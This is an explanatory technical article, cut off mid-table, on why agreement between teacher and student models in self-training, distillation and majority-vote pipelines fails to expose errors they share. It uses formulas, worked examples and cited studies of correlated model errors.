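# Errors that teacher and student models share, and why their agreement cannot reveal them

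## How training pipelines use agreement between models

A model usually learns a task from inputs paired with right answers. For many tasks nobody has supplied those answers, so developers use the inputs alone, called unlabelled data, and let models supply the answers for each other. The teacher model supplies the training targets, and the student model trains on them. They may be a large model and a small one, or two copies of one model.

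Training pipelines need a rule for separating good model-made answers from bad ones, and a common rule is to compare answers. If two models, or many samples from one model, give the same answer, the pipeline treats it as probably right. If they differ, the pipeline calls for a correction. This rule misses shared errors, where both models give the same wrong answer or accept the same false claim. Because the models agree, no correction follows, and in some pipelines the wrong answer becomes training material.

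### The training methods

In self-training, a model learns from a small labelled set, labels new inputs itself, and then trains again on those labels, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. For example, a spam filter that learned from 1,000 hand-sorted emails might sort 100,000 more and retrain on the ones it was most confident about. Most methods keep only predictions above a high confidence threshold because, as the survey *Self-Training* (2022) points out, a classifier that pseudo-labelled everything at once would perform just as it did before. *Toward Automated Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which sorts medical devices into risk classes, also requires the models to agree. It trains three different kinds of classifier and keeps a pseudo-label only if all three assign the same class and their average confidence exceeds 0.95.

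Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output. For example, a large model answers "1869" when asked when the Suez Canal opened, and a small model trains on that text. The student can also train on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that these probabilities carry more information than a single answer because they include the teacher's preferences among the alternatives. In both versions, the student usually trains on text that it did not write. When it is used, however, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and that text can be unlike anything in the teacher's examples.

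On-policy distillation deals with this by correcting the student on text it wrote itself: the student writes out a solution to a maths problem, and the teacher grades every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company of that name, uses this penalty for each token:

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})$$

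For each token the student writes, the penalty is the log of the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's, given the same preceding text. Training lowers the average penalty over the student's own writing. This average is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Suppose the student is asked when the Suez Canal opened and gives a probability of 0.9 to "1859", the year digging began. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is log 18, or about 2.9. If the teacher also gives it 0.9, the penalty is zero and the student keeps the wrong date.

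The post also gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen3 model, treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that solves the problem correctly, penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it. So even when the teacher can solve the problem, its agreement with the student on a given token shows only that both models predict that token from the preceding text. Song and Zheng make a similar point about TrOPD, a method whose "trust region" measures whether the two models predict alike, not whether the teacher is correct.

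On-policy distillation is mainstream practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then using on-policy distillation to combine them into one student.

In self-distillation, one model can also serve as both teacher and student. The teacher copy typically gets extra information, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, and the student copy learns to do without it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *UniSD* that training a model on its own supervision can consolidate its strengths but also amplify its errors.

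Majority voting needs only one model and no training. The builder samples many answers to the same question and takes the most frequent one. For example, if 40 of 64 samples give 1869, the builder takes 1869 as the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for step-by-step reasoning and reported gains of 12 to 18 percentage points for large models on maths tests such as GSM8K. Later methods used the vote as a training signal.

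### What happens to a case once the models agree

Many pipelines use a disagreement trigger, a rule that corrects, reviews or trains on a case only when two models differ or a checker rejects the answer. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a framework for extracting data from historical documents, treats agreement between independent models as its sign of quality and has people review the two outputs when they conflict. Cascades are similar. A cheap model answers, and a checking model decides which answers to pass on to a better system. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes how errors among the accepted answers go undetected. On-policy distillation applies the same rule gradually, since the correction shrinks to zero as the two models' predictions converge.

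Some builders check a few of the cases on which the models agree. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set of reasoning about audio, two language models marked the errors in each reasoning trace. Human annotators reviewed the traces with disagreements, and people spot-checked those on which the models fully agreed. In the spot check, two people working independently agreed on the position of errors over 95% of the time, which *AudioProcessBench* presents as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. This is encouraging, but the figure measures agreement between the two people, and the relevant figure for shared errors is how often they overturned what the models had agreed on.

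Learning from disagreement is older than language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced a method that trains several students on the same data, then picks the question they disagree on most as the next one to learn from. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes two learners that study different parts of each example, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. Each learner labels new training data for the other. The method's guarantee assumes that the two parts are independent given the right label.

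Other pipelines train on the agreed answer itself. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) samples many answers to an unlabelled question, takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to samples that match it and 0 to the rest. If 40 of 64 samples give 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, those 40 earn the reward and the samples that give the correct year, 1869, earn nothing. CANON, the method of *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), also trains the model towards the majority answer, by distilling from a teacher copy that has read a solution ending in that answer. Strong agreement on a wrong answer among many samples from one model is a false consensus. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards based on agreement can reinforce mistakes that a model's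 outputs share.

Agreement can also serve as a measurement, with no correction or training attached. The clearest case is the consistent-and-inconsistent ratio (CAI ratio) of Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*. They wanted to know how well a large language model labels text, for instance by sorting customer requests by intent, without an answer key. Their procedure compares the large model with a much simpler labeller, built from a small model that turns sentences into vectors and a labelled sample 5% the size of the data set. (They call this labeller the student, although it learns nothing from the large model.) It works as follows:

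1. For each new text, the simple labeller finds the five most similar labelled texts in every category, averages their similarity, and picks the category with the highest average.
2. The large model labels the same text twice, once on its own and once with the simple labeller's answer in the prompt.
3. The case counts as consistent if all three labels match, and as inconsistent otherwise.
4. The CAI ratio is the number of consistent cases divided by the number of inconsistent ones, $N_C/N_{IC}$. A data set with 80% consistent cases scores 4, and one with 90% scores 9.

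Chen and colleagues tried this on ten data sets with four models, all since superseded. The correlation between the ratio and the model's true accuracy ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They computed each correlation across data sets for a single model, so the results show that a model tends to be more accurate on the data sets where its ratio is high, which is useful for spotting hard data sets.

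There is little evidence that the ratio can identify the best model for a given data set. It identified the most accurate of the four models on six of the ten data sets, but it selected Gemini on all ten, so always using Gemini would have done as well. In its worst miss, Gemini scored 67.72% and GPT-3.5 scored 75.55%.

### Why builders rely on agreement

Training pipelines use agreement between models mainly because human labels are expensive. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours working out which path through the lung cancer treatment guidelines fitted each of 121 patients. That is over an hour per case, for a small data set. Yang and colleagues add that human checking gets more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer, and that on tasks near or beyond expert level, checkers may need a model's help to find the errors. Running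 a second model over the same cases, or the same model ten more times, is cheap by comparison.

Agreement is also evidence that an answer is right. The usual explanation, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for majority voting, is that several lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Two matching answers are therefore more likely to be right than either would be alone.

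The measurements mostly support this. Chen and colleagues found that the large models' labels were much more accurate on consistent cases than on inconsistent ones. Unell and colleagues used some expert labels to train a classifier to predict whether a treatment recommendation was correct, based on signals such as how much a model agreed with itself and with other models. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.804, which means it would rank a correct recommendation above an incorrect one about 80% of the time. When they grouped the recommendations by consistency alone, with no labels, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.666. Agreement is therefore a real but fairly noisy signal of correctness in this setting.

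The explanation from scattered errors assumes that wrong answers are close to random, but sometimes they aren't. If many texts give the same wrong date, different models will tend to repeat it. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a related problem in a deployed system for labelling videos. When the system's model is not confident, a person also labels the video, and a second person settles any conflict. The paper considers replacing these people with two or more models but rejects the idea because a second or third model often repeated the first one's label and so added little to the vote. This repetition alone does not show that the models share errors, since two excellent models would also give the same labels.

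### The four outcomes

Put one question to a teacher and a student, and there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the teacher is wrong, only the student is wrong, or both are wrong. The last one splits in two, because the wrong answers may or may not match. With the Suez Canal question, whose right answer is 1869, the cases look like this:

| Outcome | Teacher's answer | Student's answer | Visible without labels |
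|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1869 | 1869 | Match |
| Only the teacher wrong | 1859 | 1869 | Mismatch |
| Only the student wrong | 1869 | 1859 | Mismatch |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1859 | 1896 | Mismatch |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1859 | 1859 | Match |

If a question has a single right answer, a mismatch shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. A pipeline that always uses the teacher's answer will fix the student's error in the third row, but will train a correct student to give a wrong answer in the second.

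A match proves less than a mismatch. The first and last rows are identical in the only column available to the pipeline, so a log of 900 matches in 1,000 questions looks the same whether 10 of those matches are wrong or 200. The number of wrong matches depends on how accurate the two models are and on their error correlation, which is how much more often they are wrong on the same cases than they would be if their errors were independent. It also depends on how many answers are possible. Two models that both get a year wrong can differ in many ways, and the trigger flags the case if they do, but two wrong answers always match when the only options are yes or no, or a checker's pass or fail.

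Taking many samples from one model does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into two parts. The first is sampling variation, as when a model that would usually answer 1869 happens to answer 1859 more often in a small sample. Taking more samples corrects this error. The second is bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong, and taking more samples only makes that answer win the vote more consistently. Wang and colleagues regard this bias as generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and they designed their training method to limit only the damage from sampling variation.

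## Why a disagreement trigger misses shared errors

For yes/no questions, a short calculation gives the number of shared errors that a disagreement trigger misses. It also shows that two models can agree more often even as the answers they agree on are wrong more often.

### The shared error rate

Let $p_1$ be the share of questions the teacher gets wrong, $p_2$ the share the student gets wrong, and $s$ the share both get wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so $s$ is the shared error rate.

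If the errors were independent, a mistake by the teacher would give no clue about whether the student was wrong too, and $s$ would equal $p_1p_2$. To measure the departure from independence, score each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. The difference $s - p_1p_2$ is then the covariance of the two sets of scores. Dividing it by both standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$, gives the error correlation $r$:

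$$r = \frac{s - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Solving for $s$ gives the shared error rate:

$$s = p_1p_2 + r\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. It uses only false claims, so an error means accepting a false claim, but the algebra is the same for any set of yes/no questions.

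The shared error rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both models cannot be wrong more often than the better one is. It also has a lower limit. If one model wrongly accepts 60% of false claims and the other accepts 70%, they must both accept at least 30%. In general:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

These limits can differ tenfold. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 5%. The accuracy of each model therefore doesn't determine how many errors they share.

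The same quantities show how useful the trigger is. It exposes one of the better model's errors only when the other model gets that question right, so:

$$\text{share of the better model's errors exposed} = 1 - \frac{s}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

### An example with 10,000 questions

Suppose a teacher and a student answer 10,000 yes/no questions. The teacher gets 1,000 wrong (10%) and the student gets 2,000 wrong (20%). The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the formula becomes $s = 0.02 + 0.12r$.

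With independent errors, $s$ is 0.02, and the models share 200 errors. Both models are right on $10{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 2{,}000 + 200 = 7{,}200$ questions. We add back the 200 because the 1,000 and the 2,000 both include them. The models therefore agree on 7,400 answers, and 200 of those (2.7%) are wrong.

With $r = 0.5$, the two models share 800 errors. Both are right on 7,800 questions, so they agree on 8,600 answers, and 9.3% of those are wrong.

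| Error correlation | Shared errors | Agreed answers | Agreed answers that are wrong | Teacher's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 7,400 | 2.7% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 500 | 8,000 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 8,600 | 9.3% | 20% |
| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 1,000 | 9,000 | 11.1% | 0% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in every row. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, agreement rises from 74% to 86% and the number of mismatches to review falls from 2,600 to 1,400. A builder who watched only these two figures would think the pipeline had improved.

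Reviewing the mismatches can also make the teacher look more accurate as the models' errors become more correlated. With independent errors, the teacher is wrong in 800 of the 2,600 mismatches, or 31%. With $r = 0.5$, it is wrong in 200 of 1,400, or 14%. At the maximum correlation, a reviewer who checked every mismatch would find the teacher right every time, even though it is wrong on 1,000 questions.

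### How much a match proves

Before anyone compares the answers, the odds that a teacher answer is right are 9 to 1. If the student matches right answers more often than wrong ones, a match should multiply those odds by the ratio of the two rates.

If their errors are independent, the student matches 80% of the teacher's right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. A match is therefore four times as likely when the teacher is right, and it raises the odds that the teacher is right from 9:1 to 36:1. This makes agreement between independent models strong evidence that their answer is correct.

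With $r = 0.5$, the student matches 87% of the teacher's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is only about 1.08, so a match raises the odds that the teacher is right from 9:1 to 9.75:1. The chance of an error falls from 10% for any teacher answer to 9.3% for one the student matches, so a match is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Above a correlation of about 0.56, the student matches a larger share of the teacher's wrong answers than of its right ones, so a matched answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than the teacher's answers overall.

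Correlations this high do occur. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts network security alerts into four levels of severity, using two simple classifiers of different kinds. On 82,332 test cases, the classifiers were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%, a correlation of 0.61. The system settled disagreements by choosing the more severe level. The classifiers had agreed on 57% of the errors that remained.

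McDonnell and colleagues also made one of the classifiers larger. Its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point and the disagreement rate fell from 15.3% to 13.8%, but the share of errors that occurred when the classifiers agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. These changes were small, and a second data set, of hospital readmissions, showed even smaller changes in the same direction. A better model can produce fewer disagreements partly because its remaining errors overlap more with the other model's.

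Repeated samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question to GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. The models were from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1, the largest, gave its most common answer in 89% of samples on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but that answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness for every model Ding tested, but only weakly.

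### Questions with many possible answers

If a question has more than two possible answers, a shared error also requires the two wrong answers to match. Let $m$ be the share of jointly wrong cases in which they do:

$$s = m\left(p_1p_2 + r\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)$$

For yes/no questions, $m$ is 1. If a question has $k$ options and each wrong model picks one of the wrong options at random, $m$ is $1/(k-1)$, or one third for four options. The limit on $s$ from above and the exposure formula still hold with this smaller $s$.

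Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the same reasoning to work out how often two independent models would agree by chance. In terms of error rates, their formula is:

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + \frac{p_1p_2}{k-1}$$

The left-hand term is the chance that both models are right, and the right-hand term is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. This measure was developed partly because an earlier one, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement. Under error consistency, two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect similarity score, although a disagreement trigger would flag all their answers.

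Suppose the 10,000 questions have four options each. With independent errors, the models agree on about 7,267 answers, of which only 67 (0.9%) are wrong. If their errors are correlated at $r = 0.5$, both models are wrong on 800 questions. If they picked wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about 267 of these, and 3.3% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

Real models choose the same wrong answer more often than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a four-option test, they chose the same option about 60% of the time on average. At that rate, the teacher and student share 480 errors, 5.8% of their agreed answers are wrong, and disagreement exposes 52% of the teacher's errors. Adding answer options still helps expose errors, but much less than it would if the models picked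 their wrong answers at random.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) makes the equivalent point about many samples from one model. A false consensus can form only if most of the samples give the same wrong answer. If the most popular wrong answer never makes up more than half of the wrong samples, it cannot exceed 50% of all samples, so any answer that does must be right. But if every wrong sample gives the same answer, such as 1859, no level of agreement rules out an error.

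In the paper's experiments, when the majority answer was wrong, it typically made up two thirds to three quarters of the wrong samples. Agreement would therefore have to exceed about that level to guarantee anything, and for many questions the threshold is higher. A builder also cannot measure how the wrong samples are spread across answers without knowing which samples are wrong.

### Why models make the same errors

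Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To make critical systems more reliable, they had separate teams write versions of the same program and compared the outputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a common argument that comparing outputs also made testing cheap, since an output could be "assumed correct as long as both versions of the programs agree".

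Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed together. In their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that engineers cannot assume independent failures and have to assess the dependence itself, which is hard.

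Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already proposed a theory of these joint failures. Its central idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that some inputs are harder than others. This variation in difficulty alone makes failures dependent, even if the teams never communicate, and greater variation makes them more dependent.

Uneven difficulty can correlate the teacher's and student's errors even if neither model influences the other. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 yes/no questions are hard. The teacher gets 40% of the hard questions and 2.5% of the rest wrong, while the student gets 60% and 10% wrong, so their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%. If their errors are independent within each group, they share 480 errors on the hard questions and 20 on the rest. That total of 500, compared with the 200 expected if their errors were independent across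 all the questions, gives a correlation of 0.25.

Language models also have more in common than the students' programs did. Overlapping training data is one obvious source of correlation. McDonnell and colleagues attribute the high correlation between their two classifiers, which used different methods, to learning from the same examples and features. Kim and colleagues found that two models' wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Shared data could explain this finding, but it may have other explanations.

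Gorbett and colleagues ran a more direct but small test. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models to tell true claims from false ones. Training the two classifiers in a pair on separate halves of the labelled data lowered their error correlation by only 0.04 for one type of classifier and not at all for the other. The shared error rate did not change. However, the test separated only the classifiers' labelled examples, so any overlap in the language models' training text remained.

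Common misconceptions also cause shared errors, because a mistake that many people repeat appears in many texts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined 17 wrong answers from two models and drew three more samples for each. In six cases, including one about the historical origin of the ambulance, all three samples supported the same wrong answer in different words.

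Different models can also converge on the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong option would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key rather than misconceptions, since both would produce the same pattern.

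Models can also share conventions for reading and answering questions. If two models both read 03/04/2025 as 4 March, they will make the same error on every document that puts the day first. A shared habit of answering "yes" similarly concentrates both models' errors on the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models both accepted 30% of false claims when answering normally. The figure fell to 13% after the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" so that each model accepted only as many claims as a trained classifier did. On multiple-choice tests, the shared habit may involve the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, part of the models' apparent confidence turned out to depend on where an option stood in the list.

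A student trained to copy its teacher can learn the teacher's errors directly. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared distilled students with models that had the same starting weights but trained without the teacher. In one image-recognition experiment, the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate (64.2% and 64.0%), but the distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of images, compared with 19.6% for the other models. Agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement with its right ones. The table above shows the same pattern of more agreement with no real gain in accuracy. The effect almost disappeared with a differently trained teacher on the same images.

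A shrinking gap between teacher and student is therefore a poor sign of learning. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes how the gap can keep shrinking while the student's distance from the truth stays the same.

How much the student copies the teacher's errors also depends on the training objective. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made before distillation. They then used two forms of on-policy distillation. Forward KL, which pushes the student towards the token the teacher would choose at each point, raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL, the penalty in the Thinking Machines post, raised it by less than 0.05 points.

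The difference arises because reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to how often the student already writes that token. If the student makes the error 0.07% of the time and the teacher 20%, the initial push under reverse KL is about fifty times weaker. Even so, three of eight runs with one student model picked up the error over 210 steps, and versions of that student that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of samples adopted it within 42 steps.

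A teacher can also copy a student's errors. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher continued 85 wrong student solutions, from various points, to problems it could usually solve. As the teacher received more of the student's text, its success rate fell from 82% to 29%, and the share of continuations ending in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When asked to list the errors in the text instead, the teacher named errors that were as likely to be real in long passages as in short ones. A teacher is therefore less likely to copy the student's errors when it answers separately or criticises the student's work than when it continues that work.

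Misleading questions can push unrelated models towards the same wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because texts usually pair short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Similarly, a model may identify a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" as Einstein, because the association between his name and the theory outweighs the word "not".

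On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, with GPT at 8.8% and Claude at 16.2%. These rates don't measure how often several models failed on the same question, but each question had a tempting wrong option, so models that chose it would agree. In a companion test on scientists, many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Two models can therefore agree on a wrong answer even if both answer those separate questions correctly.

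## Measuring shared errors and choosing a second model

A builder can measure two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors on questions with known answers, and use the results to choose a second model.

### How to measure shared errors

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Collect questions with trusted answers that resemble the questions the pipeline will handle, and hide the answers from the models.
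2. Have each model answer every question separately, using the pipeline's own prompts.
3. Count each model's errors, the questions both get wrong, and the questions on which they give the same wrong answer.
4. Compare these counts with a chance baseline, which is the result to expect from independent errors.
5. Check the reference answers and remove the questions whose answer is faulty.

The questions need to resemble the pipeline's own because shared error rates vary widely between tests. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies answer seven sets of questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500, which contains competition maths problems, on 4% of a harder set of olympiad problems, and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question.

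The counts give two figures that are easy to confuse. The shared error rate is a share of all the questions, while the match rate, $m$ in the earlier formula, is a share of only the questions both models got wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several models failed on a problem from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is compatible with Liu's 0.4%, because strong models rarely fail together on these problems.

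The simplest chance baseline for the match rate is a random choice among the wrong options. Kim and colleagues used this baseline on two public leaderboards. The 60% match rate mentioned earlier comes from Helm, which had 71 models, 14,042 four-option questions and a baseline of 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the baseline was 12.7% and the average match rate was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the baseline. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

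Models that match more often than this baseline may share answering habits rather than a false belief. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested for such habits by showing models 32 random characters and asking them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. A stricter baseline therefore keeps each model's overall answer frequencies. Ding compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models using such a baseline, and the smaller models still chose the same wrong answers more often than it predicted.

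Overall agreement between two models also needs a baseline, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models formed their own group, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers interpret this as a sign that ability shapes answers more than vendor does. However, the strongest models would have grouped together even if their errors were independent.

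Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, then:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. In the earlier example with four options per question, the teacher and student had error rates of 10% and 20%. Independent models with those error rates would agree on 72.7% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.5 and a match rate of 60%, the teacher and student agree on 82.8%, so CAPA is $(0.828 - 0.727)/(1 - 0.727)$, or about 0.37.

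The full version of CAPA replaces single answers with the probabilities each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the other gives the reverse, they count as agreeing about half the time instead of never. A builder can compute the observed agreement without labels, but needs labels to compute the expected agreement because it depends on the models' accuracy.

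### Faulty reference answers

If two models answer a question correctly but the reference answer is wrong, the count records a shared error. Grading faults like this can make up much of a small total. Liu's four models had six unanimous "errors" on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test. Liu inspected them and found that two were grading faults. In one, the models had answered "1, 2, and 4" and the reference answer was "1, 2, 4". Removing both cut the shared error rate from 3% to 2%.

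Whether some of the remaining four cases count as shared errors depends on how strictly one reads the question. In one, all four models gave a heat of formation as 1900 kJ per mole, while the reference gave 11.44 kJ per gram, the same quantity in a different unit. In another, the models all made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, which looks much more like a shared error. With so few cases, each such judgement noticeably changes the result.

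Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest of their 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Two were about a document the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A legal assistant, a specialist and a committee had all approved this question, so expert review does not remove every fault.

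Wrong reference answers make two models' errors seem more correlated than they are, especially when the models are accurate. Suppose 1% of the reference answers are wrong and both models answer those questions correctly. Both models will then be marked wrong on the same questions. These false errors make up one thirtieth of each model's recorded errors if its recorded error rate is 30%, but a third if the rate is 3%.

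An error in the answer key can also hide a shared error. If the person who wrote the key wrongly believed that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, two models that give this date will both be marked correct. Builders should therefore check some of the answers marked correct for both models, as well as the shared errors.

Sometimes experts disagree about the right answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read 100 extracts from online maths tutoring sessions and classify why the pupil had gone wrong, for instance through a slip in the working or a misunderstood concept. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 for pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for each model and the human reference. A builder who saw only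 the models' agreement would have overestimated how well they matched human judgement.

However, the two trained people who made the reference initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 extracts (kappa was only 0.59) before settling their differences. The models had also received the same codebook and 17 worked examples, which could have pushed them towards a common reading. The study therefore shows that the models shared an interpretation that differed from the human one and found conceptual gaps more readily than people did. It is weaker evidence that the models were wrong in each case.

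The same problem affects numerical ratings. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The correlation between these differences was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But both models' differences are calculated from the same human rating, so any error in that rating raises the correlation.

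### Better models and more similar errors

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy was associated with a match rate about 5.5 percentage points higher, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy was associated with an increase of only about 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared base architecture.

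Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. Faulty reference answers could explain part of both results, since they make accurate models' errors look more alike. The blind-spot rate, the share of a student's wrong answers that a checking model accepts, also rises as students become more able.

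When models failed a question in Manrique and colleagues' legal benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so in a vote their errors would tend to support the same wrong answer. The paper gives no chance baseline for this figure, and the right one depends on how many models failed. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would already average 67%. The 87% is therefore not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which counts matching pairs.

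A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a builder who already knows which model is best. But the vote would have been a good choice for a builder who did not know, because it beat 11 of the models and the average score of all 15, which was about 0.75.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right almost 99% of the time.

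### Different models or better ones

People are often advised to choose a second model from another company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice with 15 open models from five families. They used the two types of probe mentioned earlier, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The mass-mean probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the logistic probe uses logistic regression.

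| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
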